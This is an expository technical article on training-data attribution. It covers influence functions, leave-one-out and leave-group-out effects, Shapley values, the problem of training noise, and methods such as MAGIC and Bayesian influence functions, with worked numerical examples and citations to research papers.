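# Attributing model behaviour to single training examples or to groups of them

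## What training-data attribution measures

Training-data attribution is a branch of machine-learning research that explains a model's behaviour by identifying the training data that influenced it. A model computes its outputs using numbers called parameters, which training gradually adjusts until the model does well on a large collection of examples. If a spam filter lets a fraudulent email through, its developer may want to know which training messages contributed to the mistake. Attribution methods score each message by how much it pushed the filter towards or away from that mistake, and most messages turn out to have made hardly any difference.

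*A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into three choices: which behaviour to explain, which pieces of the training data can receive credit or blame for it, and how to measure the link between the two. The pieces can be as small as a word fragment or as large as a whole dataset.

A more familiar kind of explanation attributes a model's answer to parts of the input. For an image classifier, it may be a heat map over the photograph, bright where a change to the pixels would change the answer. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this feature attribution. They distinguish it from data attribution and from a third kind, which credits internal parts of the model such as neurons, but argue that all three rely on much the same mathematics. Feature attribution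 considers how a finished model's answer would change if the photograph were altered, whereas data attribution considers how the answer for the same photograph would change if the model had learned from different data.

Training-data attribution identifies the training examples that influenced a prediction, whereas a heat map shows only which parts of the input mattered. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) trained two classifiers to tell dogs from fish, using 900 images of each. One was a support vector machine that compares images by their raw pixels, and the other was a neural network with all but its top layer frozen. Both correctly classified the same test photograph of a fish. For the support vector machine, the training images that mattered were those close to the test photograph pixel by pixel. For the neural network, pixel distance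 mattered much less, and the fifth most helpful training image was a dog.

In work on language models, "attribution" also often refers to finding a source that supports what the model wrote, as a footnote does. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls this corroborative attribution and distinguishes it from contributive attribution, which identifies the training data that led the model to write what it wrote. Training-data attribution is contributive, so the data it identifies may not support the output. Deng and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed passages from a small language model's training data and retrained it. Performance on factual questions dropped further when they removed the passages that an attribution method had picked than when they removed the passages that stated the facts. The gap seems to shrink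 in newer models.

### Leave-one-out and leave-group-out effects

A training example, written $z$, is one item in the training set: an email with its label, an image with its class, a stretch of text. The loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ is a number for how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on that example, and lower is better. Training on a set $D$ of $n$ examples looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

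$$\hat\theta_D = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i;\theta)$$

The target $f(\theta)$ is the quantity to be explained. It is most often the loss on one test input, but it can also be the average loss on a test set or a measure of social bias in a model's word representations. Methods that retrain the model can use accuracy as the target. Accuracy changes in jumps, and gradient-based methods need a smooth target, so they usually use a loss instead.

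The standard against which researchers define contribution is a counterfactual: take the data away, train again, and see how the target moves. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, write the leave-group-out effect of a set $S$ as

$$\mathrm{LGO}(S) = f(\hat\theta_{D\setminus S}) - f(\hat\theta_D)$$

where $D\setminus S$ is the training set without $S$. The leave-one-out effect is the same quantity for a set with one member:

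$$\mathrm{LOO}(z) = f(\hat\theta_{D\setminus\{z\}}) - f(\hat\theta_D)$$

A positive effect means that the target goes up when the data are removed, so if the target is a loss, the data were helping to lower it. Statisticians usually define influence by adding weight to the data, which flips the sign, as *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) points out.

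Suppose a model is a single number fitted to ten measurements by least squares, which makes it their average, and the target is that number. The measurements add up to 50, so the average is 5, and two of them are 14. Removing one of the 14s lowers the average to 4, so the leave-one-out effect is −1. Removing both lowers it to 2.75, so the leave-group-out effect is −2.25, slightly larger in magnitude than the sum of the two separate effects, −2.

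Leave-one-out scores for ten numbers can be worked out by hand, but for a real model with $n$ training examples, they take $n$ separate retrainings. *Under the Influence* (2026) calls this infeasible at the scale of large language models. Retraining can also take too much computation for much simpler models. Koh and colleagues used logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, and still left a dataset of 392,702 examples out of their main experiments because repeatedly retraining on it took too much computation. Scoring every possible group of examples takes even more retraining, since just twenty examples have more than a million subsets.

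### The influence function

The influence function estimates these effects from a single trained model. Jaeckel, Hampel and Cook developed it in robust statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it into modern machine learning. The method calculates how the best parameters respond to a tiny change in an example's weight, then extrapolates linearly to zero weight, which corresponds to removing the example.

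Let $L(\theta)$ be the average training loss, and give one example $z$ some extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training now minimises

$$L(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ this is ordinary training. Each example starts with weight $1/n$, so $\epsilon = -1/n$ cancels $z$ completely. Write $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ for the best parameters at a given $\epsilon$. At a minimum the slope is zero:

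$$\nabla L(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

Differentiating this equation with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon = 0$, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is short for $\hat\theta_D$, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which records how sharply the loss curves in every direction. Multiplying by $-1/n$ turns the rate of change into the estimated shift in the parameters when $z$ is gone, and the chain rule carries that shift over to the target:

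$$\mathrm{LOO}(z) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

The formula multiplies the gradient of the target by the inverse of the curvature matrix (the Hessian) and then by the gradient of the example. The example's gradient shows the direction and strength of its pull on the parameters. The target's gradient shows which parameter changes matter for the behaviour. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the data. Removing an example moves the parameters little in directions where the loss curves steeply, because the other examples hold them in place, and much further in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Koh and Liang compared the formula with a plain search for similar examples and found that it gives more influence to examples the model fits badly and to examples that lie in directions where the rest of the data vary little.

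For the ten measurements, with half the squared error as the loss, the curvature is 1 and the gradient for a measurement of 14 is 5 − 14 = −9. The formula gives −0.9, while the true effect is −1. For a set, the standard estimate adds up the members' individual scores, giving −1.8 for the two 14s, while the true effect is −2.25. Heo and colleagues stress that this additivity comes from the straight-line approximation; the effects of actual retraining do not add up this way.

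A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is too large to invert directly. Koh and Liang avoid forming the matrix. They approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and the target's gradient once, after which each training example requires one gradient and one dot product. Later methods replace the Hessian with simpler matrices, often one for each layer. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, ran several gradient-based methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters using four graphics processors, but each run in that benchmark scored only 512 training sequences, a tiny fraction of such a model's training data.

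The estimate's accuracy depends on the model. The derivation assumes that the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum and that training has reached it. Logistic regression meets both conditions, and Koh and Liang found that its estimates closely matched actual retraining on images of handwritten digits. They also tested a neural network with 2,616 parameters that had not fully converged after 500,000 steps. After they added a damping term to make the Hessian invertible, predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. Large networks are a harder case because, as *Under the Influence* notes, their loss surfaces are often flat or curve downwards in some directions, and training rarely runs to convergence. Deng and colleagues cite work in which the formula, applied to deep networks, tracked a different quantity from the leave-one-out effect, one that also penalises changes in the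 model's predictions.

Two recent papers try to establish what the formula does measure in a deep network. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, consider the whole range of models that repeated training on the same data could produce, and from this they recover influence functions without assuming a bowl-shaped loss. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, address the common case in which only the finished model is available. They argue that one can then measure how sensitive that model is to each example, and their benchmark for this is to train the model a little further. Against this benchmark, influence functions gave stable but surprisingly poor approximations. An influence score for a large network is therefore better read as an estimate that needs checking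 than as a leave-one-out effect computed with little compute.

### Other families of methods

Gradient tracing, best known in the form of TracIn, adds up how far an example's gradient moved the target at each training step that used it. The result describes the example's effect during one run, which may differ from the effect of training without it.

Random-projection methods such as TRAK multiply each gradient by a random matrix to shrink it to tens of thousands of numbers. They then compute scores with a formula close to the influence function and average them over several trained models.

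Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, credit an example with the change in performance when it joins a subset of the other data, averaged over all possible subsets. Leave-one-out measures only the change when every other example is already present. The number of training runs needed to calculate Shapley values exactly doubles with each added example, so practitioners approximate them.

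Researchers build a datamodel by retraining the model on many random subsets of the training data, then fitting a linear model that predicts the target from which examples were present. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution scores.

### Checking scores against retraining

According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), researchers usually justify a new method by its agreement with retraining. Some benchmarks check instead whether a method ranks known supporting examples first. Where the comparison is with retraining, the usual yardstick is Spearman rank correlation, written $\rho$. It compares two lists by order alone. One ranks the predicted effects from smallest to largest, does the same for the actual effects, and measures how well the ranks agree. With $m$ items, no ties, and $d_i$ for the difference between the two ranks of item $i$,

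$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, −1 means one is the exact reverse of the other, and values near 0 mean that one order barely predicts the other.

Suppose that removing four sets of examples changes the target by 1, 2, 5 and 40, and that a method predicts 0.5, 0.8, 1 and 3. The order is right, so $\rho$ is 1, even though the last prediction is too small by a factor of thirteen. If the method had swapped its two smallest predictions, $\rho$ would be 0.8. A high Spearman correlation is thus good evidence that a method can identify the data that matter most, but no evidence that it predicts the size of their effect correctly. This limitation may not matter to someone choosing which data to inspect, but it should matter to someone paying data suppliers in proportion to their contribution.

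The linear datamodeling score is a common test of attribution methods that assumes the scores of individual examples add up. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, retrain a model on each, and record the target; tens to hundreds of models are usually enough. They then predict the target for each subset by adding up the scores of its examples, reversing the sign if the scores measure removal, and compute Spearman's $\rho$ between predictions and results. The test therefore measures how well scores for single examples predict results for sets. Deng and colleagues list the additivity assumption among its weaknesses, especially when the subsets leave out a large share of the data.

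### Examples or sets

Deng and colleagues report that the vast majority of the literature gives scores to individual examples, which they regard as the most natural unit. Yet Heo and colleagues observe that most applications ultimately concern groups. Koh and colleagues consider groups such as the batches in which a laboratory collected its data, the demographic groups in a dataset, and the examples written by a single crowdworker. A developer with a puzzling prediction could receive ten training examples, each with its own score, or one set with a single score for its combined effect. These are different claims about the model, and retraining can support one while contradicting the other. Should an explanation name individual examples or sets?

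## Four things that "attributing to a group" can mean

Someone who asks which set of training examples explains a behaviour could be asking for any of four things.

| | Question it answers | Where the members come from | Does it need a joint effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked list | Which examples have the largest effects one at a time? | The highest individual scores | No |
| Joint set | Which examples, removed together, change the target most? | A search over possible sets | Yes, to choose the members |
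| Given group | How much did this source, class or annotator contribute? | Records that existed before attribution | Yes, one for each group |
| Discovered group | What kind of training data does the behaviour depend on? | An algorithm, often one that looks for similar examples | Only to score the group, not to form it |

*STRIDE* (2026) treats attribution as the study of the leave-group-out effect across all possible sets of training examples. Joint sets, given groups and discovered groups all require this effect for sets of several examples. A ranked list, however long, uses only the effect for each example on its own.

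### The duplicate sparrows

Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph of a bird by copying the label of the most similar of its five training photographs. The two most similar, A and B, are exact duplicates labelled "sparrow". Next come C and D, both labelled "finch", and the least similar is E, labelled "wren". The classifier therefore answers "sparrow". Let the target be 1 when the answer is "sparrow" and 0 otherwise. Training this classifier just means storing the photographs, so the effect of removing any of them is easy to work out exactly.

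If A is removed, the nearest photograph is B and the answer is still "sparrow", so the leave-one-out effect of A is 1 − 1 = 0. The same goes for B. Removing C, D or E makes no difference either, because none of them was the nearest. All five leave-one-out effects are therefore zero, even though the classifier copied its answer from one of these photographs. If both A and B are removed, the nearest photograph is C and the answer becomes "finch", so the leave-group-out effect of the pair is 0 − 1 = −1.

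*Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) calls this kind of influence "masked", meaning that an example looks unimportant until other examples are removed. Here A and B mask each other.

### The ranked list

A ranked list is single-example attribution even if it has hundreds of entries, because extending it from ten entries to twenty doesn't change the first ten or their scores. In *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) mention data cleaning and defence against poisoning (the planting of malicious training examples) among the uses of such rankings. Someone cleaning a dataset can check the labels one at a time without knowing what the examples do together.

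For the sparrow prediction, ranking by leave-one-out effect produces a five-way tie at zero, so the top two could just as well be C and E as A and B.

Taking the top $M$ examples from a ranking gives the most influential set of size $M$ if individual effects add up, but it may not if they interact. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) call this the "rank-and-pick" rule in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*. The scores need to be computed only once, whatever the value of $M$, but they argue that the rule ignores interactions and so counts near-duplicates more than once. The influence function gives identical examples identical scores, so ten copies of one photograph could fill a top ten.

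Readers can easily mistake a ranked list for a joint set, because researchers often choose examples one at a time and then test them together. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) looked for the training passages behind text that a small language model had generated. They adjusted one version of the model towards the text and another away from it, then ranked the training passages by how much the loss on each differed between the two versions. Then they removed the top 20, 50 or 100 passages together and retrained. The loss on the generated text rose more than it did when they removed the passages picked by three other methods. The experiment covered only four generated texts, but it is evidence that the chosen passages matter in combination. Some other set of 20 passages might matter more, since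 the method never compared sets.

### The joint set

A joint set is useful to people who want to challenge a conclusion. In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) imagine a teacher who thinks an automated system has graded a student's essay unfairly. If leaving out a few training essays would have produced a better grade, and the teacher can argue that those essays were wrongly labelled, there is a case for overturning the result. Yang, Jain and Wallace therefore look for the smallest set whose removal flips a prediction. This is a variant of the joint set, which is usually the set of a fixed size whose removal has the largest effect.

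Scientists can ask the same thing about a finding. Rugged terrain generally holds back economic development, but apparently not in Africa. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, ask what to make of this exception if it rests on two small island nations. They also imagine a fairness auditor who wonders whether a few records could explain why an algorithm treats a protected group differently.

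For the sparrow prediction, the joint set of size two is A and B, with an effect of −1. The other nine pairs have no effect. A and B are also the smallest set that flips the prediction.

A joint set may leave out the example at the top of the ranked list. In Konrad and Kuschnig's illustration of a straight line fitted to five data points, the single most influential point is not among the three whose joint removal changes the slope most. This is one reason finding joint sets is a hard search problem.

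There may also be more than one smallest set that flips the prediction, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the bird classifier took a vote among the three nearest photographs, with A and B labelled "sparrow" and C labelled "finch". "Sparrow" would win two to one. Removing either A or B would bring in D, another finch, and "finch" would win. A and B would then each be a smallest set, and an explanation that named only A would wrongly suggest that B had played no part.

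A large effect is also less surprising in a joint set than in a group fixed in advance, because the search picks the set for its large effect. For linear regression, Konrad and Kuschnig therefore work out how large the maximum effect tends to be under ordinary sampling variation, and test whether the observed maximum exceeds it.

### The given group

When the group is given, its members are known and only the group's effect is unknown. Koh and colleagues mention two reasons to measure that effect: to diagnose batch effects, where data collected together share some quirk, and to divide credit between data sources.

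Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, used Shapley values to score the data that 22 British health centres had contributed to models for predicting cancer, treating each centre as a single contributor. For colon cancer, Nottingham's data had a noticeably negative value, meaning that it made the model worse on average. Ghorbani and Zou suspect that the patients there were unusual. Age was the strongest predictor of colon cancer in the data as a whole, but in Nottingham the ages of healthy and diagnosed patients did not differ significantly. A score for the whole centre is useful because someone can act on it by leaving out the centre's data or investigating how it differs from the other centres' data.

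Grouping by source reveals redundant examples only when they share a source. If one website supplied photographs A and B and another supplied C, D and E, the effects of the two websites on the sparrow prediction are −1 and 0. But if the first website supplied A and C and the second supplied B, D and E, both effects are 0, because removing either website leaves a copy of the sparrow in the other.

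### The discovered group

Many datasets lack useful records of where each example came from, or have records that do not match the pattern a developer cares about. In these cases, an algorithm can form the groups. Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, divide the training data into groups so that every example belongs to exactly one, then give each group a score. They reason that similar examples can be scored together because they affect a model in similar ways. Scoring groups instead of single examples also saves computation.

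Duplicates are as similar as two examples can be, so a method that groups photographs by similarity should put A and B together and find an effect of −1. With coarser groups, it might also include C. The effect would still be −1, so it would not show that C had contributed nothing. A joint set of size two would exclude C because its members are chosen for their effect on the target, whereas members of a discovered group may only have to resemble one another.

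A single score for a group, whether the group was given or discovered, does not always measure a joint effect. Ley and colleagues' version of the influence function, like the standard one, adds up the members' scores. Adding up the leave-one-out effects of A and B in the same way gives 0 + 0 = 0, and someone who took this sum for the effect of the pair would wrongly conclude that the two sparrows had nothing to do with the answer "sparrow".

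### Shapley values as a middle case

Shapley values take account of many sets but still give a score to each example. Let $v(S)$ be the target when the classifier has only the examples in $S$, with $v = 0$ when it has none. The Shapley value of an example $z$ in a training set $D$ of size $n$ is

$$\phi(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{z\}} \frac{v(S\cup\{z\}) - v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

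The numerator measures the effect of adding $z$, so a positive value means $z$ favours the answer "sparrow". The formula averages this effect over all subsets of a given size, then averages the results over all sizes.

Photograph A makes a difference only when B is absent. Of the subsets of the other four photographs, B is absent from the empty one, from three-quarters of those with one member, half of those with two, a quarter of those with three, and not from the one with all four. The Shapley value of A is therefore

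$$\phi(A) = \frac{1}{5}\left(1 + \frac{3}{4} + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + 0\right) = \frac{1}{2}$$

The leave-one-out effect corresponds to the final term alone, so it is zero. By symmetry, B also gets one half, and the other three photographs get zero.

Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, describe an equivalent calculation in which the examples arrive in random order and each gets credit for the change it makes on arrival. A gets the credit whenever it arrives before B, which happens half the time. They also give an exact formula for nearest-neighbour classifiers, under which the even split depends on the rest of the data. If E were a sparrow too, A and B would get 0.45 each, E 0.2, and the two finches −0.05 each.

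In both versions, the five values add up to 1, the target for the full training set. Jia's team argue that this property, along with equal credit for equal contributions, makes Shapley values suitable for dividing payments among data sellers. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) objects that equal credit rewards copying. If A were the only sparrow, its owner would receive the full value of 1. A second seller could then copy the photograph, offer the copy as B, and take half the payment without adding any information.

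An individual Shapley value also does not show how examples work together. Suppose a different model answers "sparrow" only if A and B are both present. Whichever photograph is added second now gets the credit, so each again scores one half, the same as in the original case, where either photograph is enough. The Shapley interaction index, an extension that Hammoudeh and Lowd describe, scores the pair itself. It is −1 for the duplicates, because together they add less than the sum of what each adds alone, and +1 for the pair in which both are necessary.

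### Grouping test cases

Grouping the training examples is a separate choice from grouping the test cases. A developer who wants to explain a whole class of errors, such as all the finches that a classifier mistakes for sparrows, can still score the training examples one at a time. The target is then a total over the test cases, such as the summed loss mentioned in *Concept Influence* (2026). With most methods, adding up a training example's scores for the individual test cases gives the same result. Ley and colleagues point out that this does not work for some properties, such as fairness, which do not break down into contributions from individual test cases.

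The term "joint" can be confusing because papers use it differently. Hammoudeh and Lowd use "joint influence" for the influence of training data on several test cases considered together, whereas Konrad and Kuschnig use "joint" for training examples that have a strong effect when removed together.

Grouping the test cases does not reveal redundancy in the training data. Suppose a larger version of the bird classifier labels 20 photographs of finches "sparrow", and let the target be the number of these errors. For 15 of them, the nearest training photographs are the duplicates A and B. For the other five, the nearest is a single mislabelled photograph, F. In every case the next nearest is a correctly labelled finch. Removing F corrects five errors, so its leave-one-out effect is −5. Removing both A and B would correct 15, but their individual effects are still zero, so F would rank first.

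## Whether the effect of one example can be told from training noise

The bird classifier always gives the same answer after training on the same photographs. A neural network usually starts from random parameters and sees its examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce two different models. If a developer retrains the network without one example and the target changes, the change may be due to the missing example or to the randomness of the new run.

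This is the basis of an argument against single-example attribution:

1. An example's contribution is the change in the target that removing it causes.
2. Training is random, so the target varies between runs on the same data.
3. In a large dataset, removing one example changes the target less than a new random seed does. (The seed is the number that determines the starting parameters and the order of the data.)
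4. Scores for single examples are therefore often unreliable, whereas removing a larger set has a larger effect, which is easier to tell from the noise.

The claim about large datasets needs evidence. It cannot hold for every example, since some rare examples have large effects. The conclusion about larger sets also assumes that the examples in a set mostly change the target in the same direction.

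### How many training runs one effect takes

Suppose the target is the loss on one test input. Its standard deviation between runs, $\sigma$, is 0.05, and removing a certain training example raises the average loss by $\delta = 0.0005$. A researcher trains $R$ models with the example and $R$ without it, then compares the two averages. If all the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

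$$\mathrm{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{R}}$$

For the effect to lie two standard errors from zero, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance, the standard error has to be half the effect. Setting it to $\delta/2$ and solving for $R$ gives

$$R = 8\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 = 8 \times 100^2 = 80{,}000$$

The researcher can reuse, for every example, the same 80,000 models trained on the full dataset, but each example needs another 80,000 models trained without it. A training set of 50,000 examples would therefore need four billion of these additional runs.

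If the researcher removes 100 such examples together and their effects add up, the total effect is 0.05, as large as the noise, and $R$ falls to 8. The number of runs falls this far because it is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. If the 100 effects were equally large but had random signs, most of them would cancel. Their total would typically be about ten times a single effect, and $R$ would be about 800. The researcher could not tell from either result how much any one example contributed.

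Pairing the runs can also reduce the noise. If each run without the example uses the same seed as a run with it, and the paired results have a correlation of 0.99, only 800 runs are needed instead of the 80,000. But small differences early in training can grow until the paired results are no longer correlated, and the saving disappears.

### Measurements on small networks

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured the noise directly by retraining. To limit the computation, they used two tiny training sets, one of 150 images of three handwritten digits and one of 500 colour photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class collection. They trained a small image network ten times on each full set and ten times without each image in turn. Keeping the last five saved versions from every run gave them 50 models for each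 side of a comparison. They tested whether the leave-one-out effect differed from zero for every pairing of a training image with a test image, 135,000 pairs for the digits and 250,000 for the photographs.

When the runs started from different parameters, the p-values averaged 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for the photographs, far above the usual cut-off of 0.05. When every run started from the same parameters and only the grouping of examples into batches varied, the averages were 0.025 and 0.487. More complex models were noisier. With only the batches varying, the average for the digits rose from 0.025 for a two-layer network to 0.370 for a three-layer one and 0.786 for a vision transformer.

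These p-values are a better guide to which conditions are noisier than to how many effects are real. In a well-calibrated test, pure noise gives p-values that average 0.5, and real effects can only lower that average. Averages of 0.692 and 0.786 therefore suggest that the test overstated the noise, probably because the runs with and without an image shared their random starting points. Sharing them would cancel much of the noise in the difference between the averages, but the variance formula still includes that noise because it compares every model on one side with every model on the other. The test also has a fault that would make it understate the noise, since it treats those 2,500 comparisons as independent although each side is based on only ten runs.

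Pairs with stable effects were rare but appeared in most of the experiments, and Nguyen and colleagues advise trusting attribution scores only for such pairs. Finding them requires the repeated training that attribution methods are meant to avoid. A method can give nearly the same score in every run even when the true effect varies, so stable scores don't reliably identify these pairs. On the digits, the scores from one method, which compares the directions of two examples' gradients, had an average p-value of 0.003, while the true effects had an average of 0.331.

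The experiments are weaker evidence about large datasets. When Nguyen and colleagues enlarged the training sets, the p-values first rose and then fell. The researchers suggest that by then the effects had become small for every pair and so varied less. The results show that noise can hide the effect of a single example even among a few hundred images, but not that the problem grows steadily with the size of the dataset.

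### Stable and private learning

Ley and colleagues go further and argue that the effect of one example may be ill-defined. If one example out of billions is missing, they reason, the model is unlikely to change by a statistically significant amount. They add that researchers often want learning algorithms to behave this way. An algorithm is stable if removing one example hardly changes its output, a property that theorists have linked to good performance on new data. Differential privacy is a stricter guarantee, which protects the people whose records are in the data. A random training procedure $A$ is $\epsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set $O$ of possible models,

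$$P(A(D)\in O) \le e^{\epsilon}\,P(A(D')\in O)$$

For a target between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a model gives to the right answer, this guarantee limits the average leave-one-out effect to

$$\frac{e^{\epsilon}-1}{e^{\epsilon}+1}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the limit is 0.005. For a set of 100 examples, the guarantee weakens to $100\epsilon = 1$, and the limit rises to 0.46. A private procedure can therefore make the effect of each single example negligible and still allow groups of examples to have large effects.

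The argument shows that the effect of a single example can be very small, but a very small effect can still be well defined. Ley and colleagues themselves define the leave-one-out effect as the difference between two averages over training runs, which has a definite value even if it is impractical to measure. They offer no experiment to support their argument. Ordinary training does not satisfy differential privacy; engineers have to add noise to achieve it.

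### Fixing the seed

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) argue that attribution need not treat training as random. A developer often wants to know why one particular model behaves as it does, and that model came from one run with one seed. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore ask how that run would have turned out on different data if the starting parameters and data order were the same.

Let $f$ be the target after training on the altered data, and $\hat f$ an attribution method's prediction of it. Averaged over seeds, the squared error of the prediction has two parts:

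$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

A better method can reduce the first part but not the second, which is training noise and can't be predicted from the data. If the seed is fixed, $f$ no longer varies, so the second part is zero.

MAGIC treats the weight of each training example as an input to the training process and works backwards through every training step to calculate exactly how a tiny change in that weight affects the final target. Unlike the usual influence function, MAGIC doesn't require training to have reached a minimum, but both methods estimate the effect of removing an example completely by extrapolating in a straight line from the effect of a tiny change. MAGIC also requires the result of training to respond smoothly to the example weights, and many standard training recipes have to change to meet this condition.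 Each test input takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets containing 1% of the training data, retrained with the same seed, and compared the new losses with MAGIC's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. It was 0.97 for fine-tuning the language model Gemma-2B. The predictions became less accurate as the share of data removed grew towards 20%.

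The experiment tested sets of 500 images, one per cent of CIFAR-10's training images, and never the removal of one example. It still gives indirect evidence about single examples because, if effects add up, a method can predict the results for many random sets this well only if its scores for the most influential images are roughly proportional to their actual effects.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, did test single examples in a fixed run, using a different method that also follows the steps of training. They left an example out of one training step, repeated the rest of the run, and compared the change in test loss with the method's estimate. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.09 for a small image network to 0.84 for GPT-2, an early language model. Accuracy depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size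 of each update to the parameters. For a language model with about a billion parameters, cutting the learning rate to a twelfth raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.67. The estimates were also better for examples removed near the end of training, because approximation errors had fewer steps to accumulate. Graphics processors introduce small random differences even when the seed is fixed, but these accounted for little of the error. In a fixed run, then, predicting the effect of one example is harder than telling it from noise. However, leaving an example out of one step is a smaller change than leaving it out of training altogether.

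*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC itself over a much longer run. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic, and scored blocks of 512 tokens (words or fragments of words). Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the gradient that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. Even at 0.4%, this compounds to a factor of about $10^{53}$, far above the limit of about $10^{38}$ for standard 32-bit numbers. Almost 45% of the scores were not finite numbers. Capping the gradient removed the overflow, but the scores then correlated with retraining at only 0.17 and 0.22, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

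MAGIC worked well over short stretches of training. In four separate windows of 100 steps, its predictions had median correlations of between 0.86 and 0.99 with the results of retraining, again for the removal of random 1% sets. In a smaller model, the correlation had dropped to −0.08 by 400 steps.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether the scores would hold in another run, and those for single blocks did not. Rankings of the same blocks under different seeds had correlations between 0.00 and 0.08. Changing the batch size or the optimiser (the rule for updating the parameters) made the rankings disagree just as much. A fixed-seed score may help in investigating a mistake by a model already in use, but it is little help in choosing which blocks to leave out of the next model's training data.

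Patterns for whole families of data did recur from run to run. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts each appeared among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks at 2.1 to 2.6 times their share of the data. To measure a family's net effect, Lee and colleagues removed all of its blocks and continued training under three seeds. Without the worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems under any seed. When they removed the same number of random blocks instead, it solved an average of 148. The effect of removing the worked examples was far larger than the differences between seeds, though part of it may come from their having the same layout as the test problems.

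### Attributing changes in the distribution of models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues accept that training is random and that one removal from a large dataset has a tiny effect. They reject the definition of a contribution as a change in a single value of the target. Repeated training produces a whole distribution of values, and they define an example's influence as the difference between the distributions with and without it:

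$$\mathrm{DistInf}(z) = \Delta\big(\mu_D \,\|\, \mu_{D\setminus\{z\}}\big)$$

Here $\mu_D$ is the distribution of the target over training runs on $D$, and $\Delta$ is any measure of the difference between two distributions. For example, $\Delta$ can be the change in the average, which gives the averaged leave-one-out effect, or the change in the variance.

The distribution of a model's predictions across training runs can reveal effects that the average hides. In a small synthetic regression problem, removing one example shifted the average prediction most, but removing a different one changed the distribution most. The second removal moved the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. On images of handwritten digits, Mlodozeniec and colleagues predicted which examples to remove to make a network's output vary less between runs, and retraining confirmed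 the prediction.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also use this view to defend existing methods. Other researchers had found that influence functions predict leave-one-out retraining poorly, but they reply that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". A method could predict the shift in the distribution correctly and still correlate poorly with a handful of retrained models. The prediction can take little compute, because one can calculate the expected shift for each trained model and average the results, without comparing unrelated runs. Checking it by retraining still takes very many runs. A good method might therefore fail a leave-one-out test, but a bad method would too, so this defence doesn't show that the existing methods are good. Their experiments used small models and datasets, and they argue that the signal is low in large datasets without measuring it there.

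### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the variation between training runs with variation around one finished model. They repeatedly nudge its parameters at random, while a penalty keeps them close to their trained values and the training loss keeps them in regions where the model still fits the data. This gives a collection of slightly different models. In such a collection, the probability of a set of parameters falls exponentially with the total training loss, and from this a simple estimate of the leave-one-out effect follows:

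$$\mathrm{LOO}(z) \approx \mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell(z;\theta),\, f(\theta)\big)$$

The covariance is positive if nudges to the parameters that raise the loss on the training example also tend to raise the target. In that case, removing the example should raise the target.

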